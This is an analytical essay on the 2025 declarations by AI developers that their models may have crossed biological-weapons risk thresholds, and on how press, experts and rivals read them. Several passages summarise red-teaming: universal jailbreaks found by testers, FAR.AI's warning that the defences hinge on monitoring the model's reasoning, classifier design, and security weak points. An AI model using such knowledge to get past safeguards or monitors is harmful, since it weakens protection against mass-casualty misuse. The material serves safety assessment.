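The High label also covered only one of the three categories OpenAI tracks. ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 in hacking contests and on simulated computer networks, and OpenAI judged it below High in cybersecurity. It did not solve either simulated network unless testers gave it part of the solution. It showed no improvement on tests of AI research.

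The label covers both chemistry and biology, but nearly all the published evidence is about biology. OpenAI prioritizes biology because its potential for harm is greater, and it uses biology tests as indicators for both fields.

### The safeguards

OpenAI expects an attacker to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, so it focused on stopping universal jailbreaks. It also prepared for experts who want help with known threats, although it defines its High threshold only in terms of novices.

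OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers about dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve either medicine or an attack. A fast classifier scans all of the agent's traffic and sends anything related to biology to a second model, which checks whether the answer is safe to show. OpenAI can also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to law enforcement. It planned to give vetted scientists more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but not on weapons.

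The first classifier caught 96% of biology-related conversations in testing. The second model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. More than a third of what it flagged was harmless. In June, Heidecke had told Axios that even 99% would not be enough and that OpenAI needed near perfection. The 84% understates the protection because an attacker has to get past several layers, but OpenAI did not estimate how well the layers work together.

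Testers got past the safeguards in early versions. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, and 16 of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either patched each problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to information that an ordinary attacker would lack, found seven universal attacks. OpenAI patched those too, and at launch it still planned to send the institute the updated system for more testing. FAR.AI, another outside tester, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It thought ChatGPT agent was more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasons and uses tools, which could be a single point of failure.

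OpenAI expected that people might find more jailbreaks after the launch. Its *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten test questions. Only researchers OpenAI invited or approved could take part, and they could not start until 29 July, twelve days after the release.

OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, but left the safeguards on. Some participants were experienced testers with no background in biosafety, and others were contractors with training in science or engineering but not biology. They took two one-hour quizzes, one using search engines and other ordinary resources, and the other using those resources plus ChatGPT agent. Average scores on one subject were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it, compared with 37.8% and 36.9% on the other subject.

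OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and concluded that there was none. The p-values for an effect above that benchmark were 0.95 and 0.99, which supports the conclusion, but a trial of this size could easily miss a smaller effect. Because the safeguards were on, the scores also do not show whether the model without them had crossed the threshold.

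OpenAI also used the quiz results to assess one of the remaining risks it listed, that users might piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking questions over several sessions. It considered this risk low because the novices had not gained much. But the novices had an hour for each quiz, and OpenAI's own threat model involves attackers who persist for weeks or months.

### Security

OpenAI disclosed much less about how it protects the model from theft. The Preparedness Framework requires a long list of security practices for a High model, including tightly restricted access, round-the-clock monitoring, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and regular independent audits. In the system card, OpenAI named only broad types of protection, such as access controls, limits on outgoing data and a programme to detect insider threats. It did not go through the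 framework's list or, as Anthropic had, name the kinds of attacker it expected to stop. Much of the wording also matches OpenAI's June post, which described security it already had, so readers cannot tell what, if anything, the High label changed.

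## How did the press, experts, critics and other developers respond?

Most people learned of the two announcements from journalists, who had to fit a heavily hedged message into a headline and a few paragraphs.

### What the news stories kept and dropped

Eight news stories differed widely in how they covered the companies' doubts. Four are about Claude Opus 4: Perrigo's exclusive in TIME, a CNBC story republished by the Dallas station NBC DFW, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse*, and Crouse's TechRepublic article *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). The other four are about ChatGPT agent: Nolan's in Fortune, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*.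 The sample is small and mixes large outlets with specialist ones, so it cannot show how the press as a whole responded.

| Story | The doubt, as reported | Place in the story |
|---|---|---|
| NBC DFW (CNBC) | Anthropic had not determined whether the model had crossed the line | Summary at the top, then third paragraph |
| Perrigo (TIME) | Anthropic was "not entirely certain" of the risk but had not ruled it out | Sixth paragraph |
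| Crouse (TechRepublic) | The model had not "technically passed" the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out the risk | Fourth paragraph |
| The Decoder | It was unclear whether the model strictly needed ASL-3 | Last paragraph |
| Nolan (Fortune) | OpenAI could not say for sure and had no definitive evidence | Fourth to sixth paragraphs |
| Transformer | OpenAI's disclaimer, quoted in full | Seventh paragraph |
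| IBTimes UK | No direct evidence that the model "has enabled" severe harm | Under a heading on bioweapons |
| Semafor | "Might" and "potentially", with no mention of the missing evidence | Nowhere |

CNBC's story is the most faithful of the eight. It is also short, so lack of space does not excuse the others.

The headlines about Opus 4 in TIME, The Decoder and TechRepublic were about safeguards, as the ASL-3 label itself is, while all four headlines about ChatGPT agent led with the danger. According to Fortune's headline, OpenAI had warned that the agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development", a claim OpenAI had declined to make. Someone who read only the headlines would have thought OpenAI's news was much more alarming than Anthropic's, although the two companies had announced nearly the same thing.

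Nolan also explained the High label by writing that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which presents OpenAI's definition of the threshold as a finding about the model.

Semafor kept the important word "treating" but left out OpenAI's doubt. It reported that the model could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", quoting from the sentence in which OpenAI admitted it had no definitive evidence of this. Transformer, which Semafor cited, had opened with the same fragment but gave the whole sentence further down. IBTimes UK changed the disclaimer from one about what the model could do to one about what it had already done, which reveals little about the risk because a newly released product will have enabled no attacks, however capable it is.

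Crouse erred in the other direction, since "hasn't technically passed" turns an open question into a no.

By June, journalists were already starting to leave the doubt about Opus 4 out of their background paragraphs. Axios still wrote of a "potential risk", but Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, an article for eWeek, attributed Anthropic's safeguards to "the model's higher risk". The journalists were not entirely to blame, since Kaplan and Barak had both given them stronger statements than those in the system cards.

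### Praise for the caution, doubts about the safeguards

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gave the warmest response. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* praised OpenAI for using the High label "even without definitive evidence of risk" and called this kind of precaution essential with emerging technologies. Because the praise was for OpenAI's conduct, it would stand even if ChatGPT agent turned out to be harmless. Teran still wanted to know how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet scientists who asked for fuller answers, and how quickly it could catch someone with bad intentions.

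Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, also credited OpenAI but expressed unease that the public had to rely on "the good graces of AI companies". Perrigo had made a similar point about Anthropic, which judges its own compliance and faces no outside penalty for breaking its policy beyond possible damage to its reputation.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, thought the companies had changed their whole argument for safety. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* explains that a developer can show either that its model lacks dangerous capabilities or that the model is safe even if it has them. Until May 2025, companies had argued that their models lacked the capabilities. Now they conceded that their best models might have them, so their case for safety depended on whether the classifiers and the security worked.

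Stein-Perlman had complained earlier that the companies' published tests did not support their claims that their models were harmless in biology. If that is right, the 2025 declarations may reflect companies dropping a claim they could not back up more than a sudden jump in danger.

Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence that their classifiers were robust, but was less impressed with their security. The research organisation RAND rates defences against theft on a scale that goes up to SL5, and Stein-Perlman considered SL3 appropriate for current models, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. Anthropic claimed to be protected against organised cybercriminals, but its standard made an exception for insiders who can get access to systems that handle the weights. Stein-Perlman thought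 this exception could cover a lot of people, as well as anyone able to hack one of them.

Stein-Perlman also expected nearly all the danger to come from later, more powerful models. On that view, the 2025 safeguards matter mainly as a test of whether the companies are honest and well prepared.

### The suspicion of marketing

Some people thought the warnings served the companies' interests. Jackson, writing on 20 June 2025, found it "notable" that OpenAI had published its June post on biology one day after accepting a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, but stated no conclusion. The timing is weak evidence, because OpenAI had been giving much the same warning since February.

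Two other facts that Jackson reported are better evidence of self-interest. In March, Anthropic had written to the White House urging immediate action on AI security, after its own tests showed that Sonnet 3.7 was getting better at tasks relevant to biological weapons. In June, Congress was considering a bill that would have stopped the states from regulating AI for ten years. Alarming test results would be useful to a company that wanted regulation or wanted to influence it, but they could also be true.

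The companies' replies addressed different parts of this criticism. Barak was responding to people who think that "biorisk is not real". Kaplan talked about the commercial cost, telling Perrigo, "We really don't want to impact customers." Anthropic argued that its policy gave it a commercial reason to finish the safeguards in time, since it would lose customers if it could not release a model. The declaration would therefore be a fairly expensive way to advertise, though perhaps not a very expensive one, because the narrow classifiers were meant to leave ordinary users unaffected.

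OpenAI's label also made it harder to attribute the warnings to one company's outlook. Anthropic had been talking about these risks for years, so a sceptic could dismiss Opus 4's safeguards as typical of the company. That explanation doesn't fit OpenAI, although both companies could have had the same commercial motive.

Much of the harsher criticism came from people who believed the danger was real and thought the companies were doing too little about it. TIME published its story before the launch, then temporarily took it down. The same day, the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* used the news to accuse Anthropic of changing its promises.

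### What official readers did with the declarations

The declaration about Opus 4 appeared in a government-commissioned report within four weeks. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI, and asked a group of academics for advice instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in its final version on 17 June, states that the evidence that AI could help novices with weapons had grown since the March draft, and that the companies' own reporting "reveals concerning capability jumps".

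The report to the governor used Opus 4 as one of its examples but misstated Anthropic's hedge. It said Anthropic had added safeguards because the company "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed". Anthropic meant that it could not rule out that they *were* needed. The error is probably just a slip with a double negative, but it shows how hard the message is to repeat correctly, even for specialists. A paragraph later, the report stated without any hedge that Opus 4 had demonstrated dangerous capabilities, including helping users to source nuclear-grade uranium.

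Three days later, in an eWeek article about OpenAI's warning, Jackson wrote that "a group of AI experts" had found growing evidence of biological risk, apparently referring to this report. The report relied heavily on what the developers said about their own models, but a reader could easily have mistaken the experts' finding for independent confirmation of OpenAI's warning.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach to company statements, with outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. They wrote that only time would tell whether the companies' published thresholds came with real accountability.

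Their report fed into legislation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. But Newsom had asked for the report eight months before Anthropic's declaration, and the draft came out two months before it, so the declaration gave Bommasani and colleagues a new example for an argument they were already making.

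The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment backed by about 30 countries, used more careful wording. In October 2025, the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the evidence on biological weapons "limited and contested" and described the new safeguards as precautions taken "despite incomplete evidence about real-world risks". Three of the report's leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained in a Transformer article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that the companies could neither prove that their models posed a risk nor rule it out. According to the second update, which Bengio (2025) and 68 co-authors published in November, three leading developers were in this position.

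The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, lists these releases among the year's main changes and also keeps the phrase "unable to rule out". Other changes on the list include gold-medal performance in mathematics and more frequent reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Unlike those changes, which were things AI systems or attackers had done, the change in biology was that developers had become unsure and acted on their uncertainty.

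### Google's early warning

Google DeepMind, the third developer, released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, two weeks after ChatGPT agent came out. This version of Gemini explores several approaches to a problem at once. Google's framework sets a risk threshold, called a "critical capability level", for each kind of risk. It also sets a lower "alert threshold", which is meant to warn the company that a model is getting close.

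Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google had not decided whether the model had reached the critical level, at which it could significantly help someone with few resources cause mass casualties. The results table lists this as "More evaluation needed", and in the meantime Google took "a precautionary approach" and added safeguards.

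Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test that Google reported, including virology questions from SecureBio. Experts who read its longer answers found some of them more precise and potentially usable, though not consistently. Google concluded that the model gave real help at some stages of some routes to a weapon. It also pointed out that such an attack is difficult to carry out and prone to failure.

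Google's statement is a little more informative than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because it has an extra step, so readers learn that the model has passed one mark and that it is unknown whether it has reached the next. But Google kept the details of its threat models secret, and Stein-Perlman complained that it had published almost nothing about its safeguards.

Journalists could also misreport the extra step. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model had "crossed a critical threshold" in some areas and then that it "may have reached" the early warning threshold. Google had said that the model reached the early warning threshold, but was undecided about whether it had reached the critical level.

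### xAI reported the scores but declared nothing

Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety test results. It had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its models' capabilities and risks, and it did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether a system card existed. Employees of rival companies criticized xAI's handling of safety in comments quoted by Transformer. Barak called it "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities.

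The results came out on 20 August, in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). They were striking:

| Test | Human experts | Grok 4 through the API | Grok 4 on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (text questions only) | 22.1% | 60% | 71% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 38.4% | 47% | 44% |

Ho and Berg noted that no model had scored above 43.8% on the virology test when Anthropic released Opus 4. The scores are not strictly comparable, because xAI left out the questions with images. Still, xAI described Grok 4's biology capabilities as "expert-level" and its area of highest concern, and it added filters for biological and chemical weapons. Citing a recent paper, it wrote that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for making bioweapons, a stronger claim than Anthropic or OpenAI had made in their system cards.

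xAI did not say whether Grok 4 had crossed a capability threshold. It concluded that, with the safeguards, the model "presents a low risk" of malicious use, and warned that a high score means greater capability, "not necessarily increased risk". Outsiders disagreed on how to count this. Stein-Perlman listed xAI as the fourth company to say that its models might be dangerous, while Bengio and colleagues named only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

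Critics also faulted xAI's safeguards. Stein-Perlman noted that Grok 4 answered direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent, and called xAI's security claims "very implausible". *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, argued that the framework xAI published at the same time did very little to reduce risk.

### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta had a published framework, which appears on METR's December 2025 list, but neither Bengio and colleagues nor Stein-Perlman named the company. In July, Transformer had singled out Meta as a company that still released powerful models with open weights. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, so classifiers like Anthropic's would not help.

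*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that Meta released a model called Muse Spark in April 2026 and claimed that it refused 98% of requests related to biological weapons. The declarations by Anthropic and OpenAI were about how much help a model could give if it complied, which a refusal rate does not measure.

METR's list includes no company from mainland China. Three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, had promised at Seoul to publish frameworks, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) found that none had done so. Worldwide, eight of the twenty signatories had broken the same promise.

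DeepSeek reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not disclose the results. The social enterprise Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published any results of risk evaluations. A developer that has not published a threshold cannot announce that a model has reached it, so silence from these companies does not mean that their models were weaker or safer.

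The nearest Chinese equivalent was a July 2025 framework that the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory developed with Concordia AI. It has "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. A developer that crosses a red line may have to restrict the model's development or release. The laboratory offered the framework as an example for others to adopt.

### Did one declaration lead to another?

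Anthropic hoped other companies would follow its example. It has argued that its policy starts a "race to the top", and Kaplan told Perrigo that industry practices might improve if Anthropic could restrain itself without losing money. OpenAI used the High label eight weeks after Opus 4, and Google issued its warning two weeks after that.

The order fits Anthropic's hope, but a simpler explanation is that all three companies were testing similarly capable models, partly with questions from the same supplier, and would probably have started getting worrying results at about the same time anyway. OpenAI had issued warnings before Anthropic's declaration. Google already had its alert system running, and by June it had reported that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic's example may have made it easier to admit such results in public, though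 this is a guess.

The safeguards are the most concrete outcome, but they followed from decisions inside the companies, which could have installed them without telling anyone. The UK AI Security Institute's work on ChatGPT agent did not depend on a public announcement either, since it happened before the public had heard of the label. Transformer suggested that this work might be the first time a government body had directly made a model safer.

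The public statements may have had some effect on xAI. Employees of rival companies criticised it in the same week that OpenAI published a detailed system card, and xAI published its own about a month later. But xAI had already committed at the Seoul summit to publish something of the kind, and in July the EU had published a code of practice asking developers for safety frameworks.

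## What could outsiders and rivals infer from the announcements?

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI were honest in everything they published about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, what people could learn depended on how much they read. Some saw only the label, "ASL-3" or "High". Others also saw the company's caveat that it did not know whether its model had crossed the threshold. A few read the system card, with its test scores and expert opinions.

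### The label, the qualification and the system card

A careful reader could have answered these questions from each:

| Question | Label alone | Label and qualification | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are stronger safeguards in place? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with test results |
| Was the company still confident that the model was below the threshold? | Probably not | No | No, and the scores help to explain why |
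| Could a novice build a weapon with the model's help? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but experts saw serious errors |
| How far past the threshold is the model? | Unknown | It may not be past it | Unknown, apart from scores on particular tests |
| What can it do in other fields? | Unknown | Unknown | Partly answered |
| Which company is ahead? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The label "ASL-3" strictly implies only that new safeguards are in place. Outsiders could reasonably guess that Anthropic's tests no longer gave it confidence in the model, because the classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests, which the company would otherwise have reason to avoid. But according to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's post announcing the decision, the company can also use a higher standard "than we are sure is needed".

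"High" is more misleading on its own than "ASL-3", because someone who took it literally would conclude that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice. The qualification withdrew that claim, whereas for "ASL-3" it gave the reason for the safeguards.

One commenter on the forum page of *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* thought the Opus 4 system card was nice overall but was "slightly confused" about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had.

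Nobody could work out from the label or the qualification whether a novice would succeed. The thresholds concern how much a model helps, and a lot of help may not be enough. If a model raised a beginner's chance of success from one in a million to five in a million, the uplift would be fivefold and the beginner would still almost certainly fail. (These figures are invented.)

Readers who knew the frameworks could at least infer an upper limit on the models' capabilities, because Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-4 and OpenAI's rules would not have let it launch a model at Critical. Opus 4 could still be anywhere from no real help to a science graduate to just short of substantially helping a state weapons programme. If a model is "just barely below the threshold" for ASL-3, Anthropic's policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer limit its further training, but the public would see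 only an ordinary ASL-2 label.

Outsiders also could not infer anything about a model's hacking ability from the labels. Anthropic had not set a hacking threshold in 2025 because it was unsure where to set one, and had promised only to keep assessing the risk. OpenAI had a hacking threshold, but a "High in biology" label does not show whether a model has reached it.

Outsiders could not tell from the announcements which company was ahead. A label appears when a company releases a model, and the company may have better models that it has not released. Anthropic's label came eight weeks before OpenAI's, which could mean that Anthropic had a stronger model, a stricter rule or just an earlier launch date.

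The system cards are much more useful, mainly because they describe the kind of help a model gives. Experts told OpenAI that ChatGPT agent could compress days of research into minutes. SecureBio's testers found it more accurate than earlier models at identifying which approaches would do the most harm for the least effort. Some of this information was also available in the trade press. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reported experts' mixed verdict on Opus 4.

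Outsiders need to interpret the numbers in the cards with care, though. OpenAI warns that its margins of error may be too narrow on small tests, because they mostly reflect how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same questions repeatedly and do not fully allow for the choice of questions. It had also switched to a harder set of hacking challenges, on which models score roughly 30–50% lower, so nobody could compare the new scores with those in earlier cards. The cards can also contain mistakes. Anthropic (2025) corrected wrong figures for one test, unrelated to weapons, in its Claude 4 card that September.

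Even diligent outsiders saw less than the people who made the decision. OpenAI published a summary of an internal safeguards report that contains details that could help an attacker.

### Why "ASL-3" and "High" cannot be ranked

It is tempting to ask which label is more serious. There is no answer, because the two companies were measuring different things:

| | Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold | OpenAI's High threshold |
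|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | A model | A deployment, including its tools |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Kind of help | Obtaining, making or using a weapon | Creating a known threat |
| Point of comparison | Online resources of 2023 | Tools of 2021 |
| If the evidence is unclear | The company must treat the model as above | Company leaders use their judgement |
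| Main evidence in 2025 | A planning trial, scored tests and expert opinion | Scored tests and expert opinion |

A model can reach either threshold without reaching the other. If it offered novices more than the tools of 2021 but no more than the online resources of 2023, it could be High and still fall below CBRN-3. A model that helped people only with radiological weapons could reach CBRN-3 without being High, since OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its main categories in April 2025. OpenAI did so partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

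Outsiders also cannot tell from the label which attacks the safeguards are for, because the companies had different kinds of harm in mind. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic was targeting "the most pernicious" misuses and was not trying to block every biological weapon that could kill people without causing a pandemic.

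The two companies also labelled different things. OpenAI wrote that it was treating "this launch" as High, and the launch combined a model with a browser and a terminal for running code. Since the system's advantage over o3 was in searching for and combining sources, the same model without a browser might not have qualified as High. Anthropic applied its label to Opus 4 itself, regardless of which product used it.

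The decision rules matter at least as much. Only Anthropic has to treat an unclear case as above the threshold, so the two companies could honestly give different labels to identical models with identical scores.

Labels from one company are easier to compare. Anthropic assessed Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at the same time, with the same tests and the same rule, so when only Opus 4 got ASL-3, outsiders could reasonably conclude that Anthropic thought it was the more dangerous model.

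### How a small difference became a new label

Comparing labels from one company can still mislead people about how much its models differ. OpenAI placed o3 below High in April 2025 and treated ChatGPT agent as High in July. From the labels alone, this looks like a big jump in three months.

The system card shows nothing of the kind. ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on most of the tests for dangerous capabilities. On two tests of factual accuracy, it did slightly worse than o3 with browsing, scoring 91.4% against 95.4% on one and 94.3% against 96.6% on the other. (OpenAI thought that flaws in its marking might explain some of the gap on the first.)

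A modest gain can change a model's label if the model is already near a threshold, while a much larger gain further down the scale may not. By OpenAI's own account, its models were already close to the threshold, so a modest gain was enough. OpenAI had also made its scale coarser in April 2025, when it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its practical decisions.

When a company changes a model's risk label, outsiders can reasonably infer that the company's rules now require something different, but they can infer little about how much the technology has changed.

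### What a rival laboratory could learn

The companies' documents don't show how rival laboratories or governments read the labels, so we can only work out what they could have learned. Rivals clearly did read each other's frameworks. OpenAI says in footnotes to its framework that its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track.

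A competing laboratory can find out what a released model can do by paying for access and running its own tests. It can use published questions, such as those in FutureHouse's ProtocolQA dataset, which OpenAI adapted for one of its biology tests. The results would give it a much better idea of the model's general ability in biology than the label "High" does.

A rival can't easily test the model without its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic could each switch off their own safeguards, but a rival would get refusals and blocked answers, and might lose its account. When OpenAI put two days of its own testers' conversations through its enforcement process, the reviewers banned the accounts of everyone who had been active. So a rival mainly learned from the announcement what the developer thought of a version the rival could not use.

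A laboratory whose model gets similar scores on similar tests learns from the announcements that another company saw such results and decided not to vouch for its own model's safety. That would make it harder for the laboratory to tell its board, or a regulator, that there was nothing to worry about.

The launches also showed that safeguards of this kind could work in a commercial product. Anthropic had published research on its classifiers before running them on its best model, but a rival could reasonably have wondered whether they would be too slow, expensive or annoying for customers. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that when one company commits to a measure in its safety framework, it becomes harder for others to claim that the measure is impractical.

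A rival could copy much of the safeguards' design. Anthropic explained that it sorts uses into three groups (prohibited, clearly acceptable, and potentially acceptable but relevant to weapons), then generates examples of each to train its classifiers. When someone finds a new jailbreak, another model produces many variations on it, and Anthropic uses these to train a classifier that blocks similar attacks. OpenAI described its two-stage monitoring and set out its categories of dangerous biology. Anthropic said it hoped its report would help other companies build similar protections, so it probably wanted rivals to have this information.

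Anthropic revealed little about how to build a model as good as Opus 4, and OpenAI revealed little about how to build ChatGPT agent. Neither company's announcement contained a training recipe. Rivals also could not work out how much computing power went into Opus 4 from the fourfold rise in effective compute that triggers a full assessment. Other conditions can trigger an assessment too, and better algorithms count towards the rise, so even a confirmed fourfold increase would not reveal how many chips Anthropic had used.

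If a model needs ASL-3 security that Anthropic does not yet have, the company's policy requires it to pause training comparable or stronger models. By announcing that the security was in place, Anthropic also let competitors know that this rule would not slow it down.

A rival's announcement could affect OpenAI's own safeguards. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the risk already posed by other companies' models that have crossed a threshold, and public evidence of how well those companies safeguard them. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

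Anthropic's declaration could not have justified this, because Opus 4 came with safeguards and Anthropic had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold. But the provision gives OpenAI a reason to care about what other companies declare. When a company publishes high scores and no declaration, as xAI did with Grok 4, OpenAI has to decide for itself whether the model has crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure risk against each other. Anthropic also makes its rules depend on rivals. The July 2026 version of its policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

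Rivals may have learned less from the declarations than the public did, because they had other sources. Anthropic shares some of what it learns with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also organised an expert meeting that helped Anthropic develop its biological threat models. Anyone who had read OpenAI's June post already expected a High model soon, so they mostly learned from the July announcement which product it was.

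### What a rival state could learn

A government that wanted to steal an American company's model could learn from the Opus 4 announcement that Anthropic thought the weights were worth heavy protection but did not think that protection would stop a determined state. Perrigo reported that the company still judged itself vulnerable to nation-state-level attackers and aimed to fix this by the time it needed ASL-4.

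A competent intelligence service could already have known that Claude's weights were valuable, since Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, by Perrigo's account. It could also have known that ASL-3 security was not meant to stop attackers like itself, because Anthropic's published policy excluded them, along with about ten non-state groups with similar resources. The announcement added that this standard now protected a particular model that Anthropic suspected of being dangerous.

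Anthropic leaves these attackers out because, it says, ASL-3 models should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons experts has little use for a tool that helps beginners. That reasoning makes sense for weapons, but a state might also steal a model to write software, speed up its own AI research or study how the model works. It would then have a working copy without the classifiers, but not the method for training the next model.

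The details Anthropic published may have been more useful to a spy than the label. The exception for insiders that Stein-Perlman criticised was new. Until shortly before the launch, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's record of its revisions. An intelligence service that recruits employees would notice the change. In its report on the activation, Anthropic also says that 5.2% of its staff worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5–10% that its standard calls for. It describes the limits on outgoing data as "preliminary" and says it was still reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls. But many of the other measures it lists are standard practice, so a capable attacker would expect them.

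OpenAI, which had not named the attackers it expected to stop, gave much less away.

A government interested in building biological weapons would have found little encouragement in the announcements, since neither company had placed its model at the higher level, where it could substantially help experts. The announcements were more relevant to governments as potential victims. A pandemic started by an amateur in one country could spread to its rivals, so rival states also had reason to want the safeguards to work.

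### Why interested parties speak in categories

Economists have a well-known explanation for why someone with private information might report only a rough category. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who messages a less informed receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender in effect reports only which range the truth falls in.

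An invented example shows why. Suppose a model's danger is a number from 0 to 100, every number is equally likely, and only the company knows the model's number. The public chooses how strictly to respond on the same scale and wants the response to match the danger. The company always wants a response 10 points milder than that.

A company can't credibly report its model's danger as an exact number. If the public believed such numbers, a company whose model had a danger level of 60 would report 50 to get the response it wanted. The public would expect this and stop taking the numbers at face value.

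A line at 70 does give the company a reason to report truthfully. When the company reports "below", the public knows only that the danger is between 0 and 70, so it responds at the midpoint, 35. When the company reports "above", the public responds at 85. A company with a danger of 60 wants a response of 50, which is closer to 35 than to 85, so it truthfully reports "below". A company with a danger of 80 wants a response of 70, which is closer to 85, so it truthfully reports "above". At exactly 70, the company wants a response of 60, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference.

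A line at 50 would fail. The response would be 25 to a report of "below" and 75 to a report of "above". A company with a danger of 55 would want a response of 45, which is closer to 25 than to 75, so it would falsely report "below".

The number of possible categories depends on how far apart the two sides' preferred responses are. Three categories would work if the company wanted a response only 5 points milder, but no message could be informative if it wanted one 25 points milder or more. According to *Cheap Talk*, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but the receiver can learn nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed.

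The theory sets a maximum number of categories a sender can use, and every smaller number is also possible, according to lecture slides from Columbia University. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof but confirmed that the theorem is correct.) So even if the companies' interests did shape their messages, their use of only two categories does not show that a finer scale was impossible. Google's extra alert level is a small example of a finer scale.

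This is probably not why the 2025 labels were coarse, despite the resemblance to a risk threshold. The theory assumes that the sender knows the truth exactly, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not know how dangerous their models were. Without that knowledge, even a company that wanted exactly what the public wanted could not have reported a precise level of risk.

The categories were also meant to trigger safeguards, so they needed only as many levels as there were sets of safeguards. This is more or less why OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium". And the companies had more than one audience. Anthropic could share sensitive results with testing partners, whose interests were close to its own, but potential attackers could read anything it told the public.

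Sobel and Crawford's theory also assumes that the receiver cannot check what the sender reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with theories in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. The announcements fall between the two, because outsiders could check some claims about the released models but had to take the companies' word for how the versions without safeguards behaved.

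### Secret strength and the causes of war

Fearon, a political scientist, studied a related problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He asked why countries fight when a deal would leave both better off. In one of his examples, two states are dividing $100. War costs each of them $20, the winner takes everything, and each has an even chance of winning. War is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both should prefer any deal that gives them more than that. But if each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

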